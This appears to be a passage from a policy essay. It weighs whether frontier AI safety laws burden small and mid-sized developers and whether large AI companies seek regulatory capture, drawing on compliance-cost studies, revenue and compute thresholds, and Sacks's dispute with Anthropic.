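Studies of the whole economy disagree about whether regulation burdens small firms most. Crain and Crain (2010), in a study for the US Small Business Administration, put the cost of federal regulation at $10,585 per employee in firms with fewer than 20 workers and $7,755 in firms with 500 or more. Critics objected that the study inferred much of the cost from an international survey of opinions about regulation. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, used records of the jobs people held to estimate the share of each workplace's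 wage bill spent on compliance, which averaged 1.34%. The share was highest at workplaces with about 500 employees and lower at smaller and larger ones.

Exemptions for small firms, combined with economies of scale for large ones, would produce that pattern. The three invented companies show it too. C's lighter duties cost 0.45% of its revenue if it trains a frontier model, B's lean program costs about 1% once it crosses the threshold, and A's gross cost is at most 0.24%. On these numbers, the main concern is the mid-sized developer, which has lost its exemption but does not yet have A's scale.

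### Do large developers want regulation to keep rivals out?

Regulatory capture is when an industry or its leading firms bend regulation to their own benefit. Sacks has accused Anthropic of this for more than a year. In October 2025 he said it was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The alleged strategy is to frighten the government into passing rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would remove start-ups and open-source models as competitors.

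Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and argued that simple national standards could protect smaller firms, according to The Decoder. Amodei answered more fully in August 2026, saying that Anthropic tries to design its proposals to slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an edge. He pointed to the proposals' exemptions, which are based on revenue, training cost and capability (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV*).

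The texts largely support Amodei, because they exempt start-ups, and a company trying to exclude start-ups would want the duties to apply to them. In 2025, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested cutoffs of about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending. By June 2026, Anthropic had raised its proposed revenue cutoff to $500 million, which exempts more companies, but it had lowered its compute threshold. When it endorsed SB 53, it called 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point" that might miss some powerful models, and it now proposes 10^25. Because the revenue test still applies, the lower compute threshold mainly adds large companies whose models lag behind the frontier.

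Compliance is also a small barrier compared with the cost of chips. A developer that has raised $150 million for a training run of 10^26 operations will not abandon it because lighter duties add $90,000. Even B's $4.89 million program would add only about 3% to the cost of the run. Amodei concedes that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power. That tendency would exist without any safety law.

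Large developers also disagree too much to look like a cartel. They split over SB 1047, and OpenAI's president helped fund a political group whose first target was the sponsor of New York's law. A Massachusetts state senate proposal would make big developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic is at odds with other large companies over it. Three reviews a year at the price of the Illinois audit would cost between $1.4 million and $14.4 million. Google could pay that as easily as Anthropic, so a wish to burden poorer rivals can't explain why they disagree.

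Sacks has an interest in the matter because his venture capital firm invests in start-ups. That doesn't make him wrong, and his argument would apply fully to a law without a size test.

Large developers help to write the rules that will bind them, and this kind of influence seems more plausible than the one he describes. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, in the week its chief executive met congressional leaders. Anthropic gave its draft to a small number of congressional offices. Hashim thinks that draft reads like business interests winning out over safety, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court before blocking a model, and the court would have to consider the harm to the developer. If he is right, Anthropic used its influence to limit the government's power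 over it, which would leave the public with a weaker law but would not harm start-ups.
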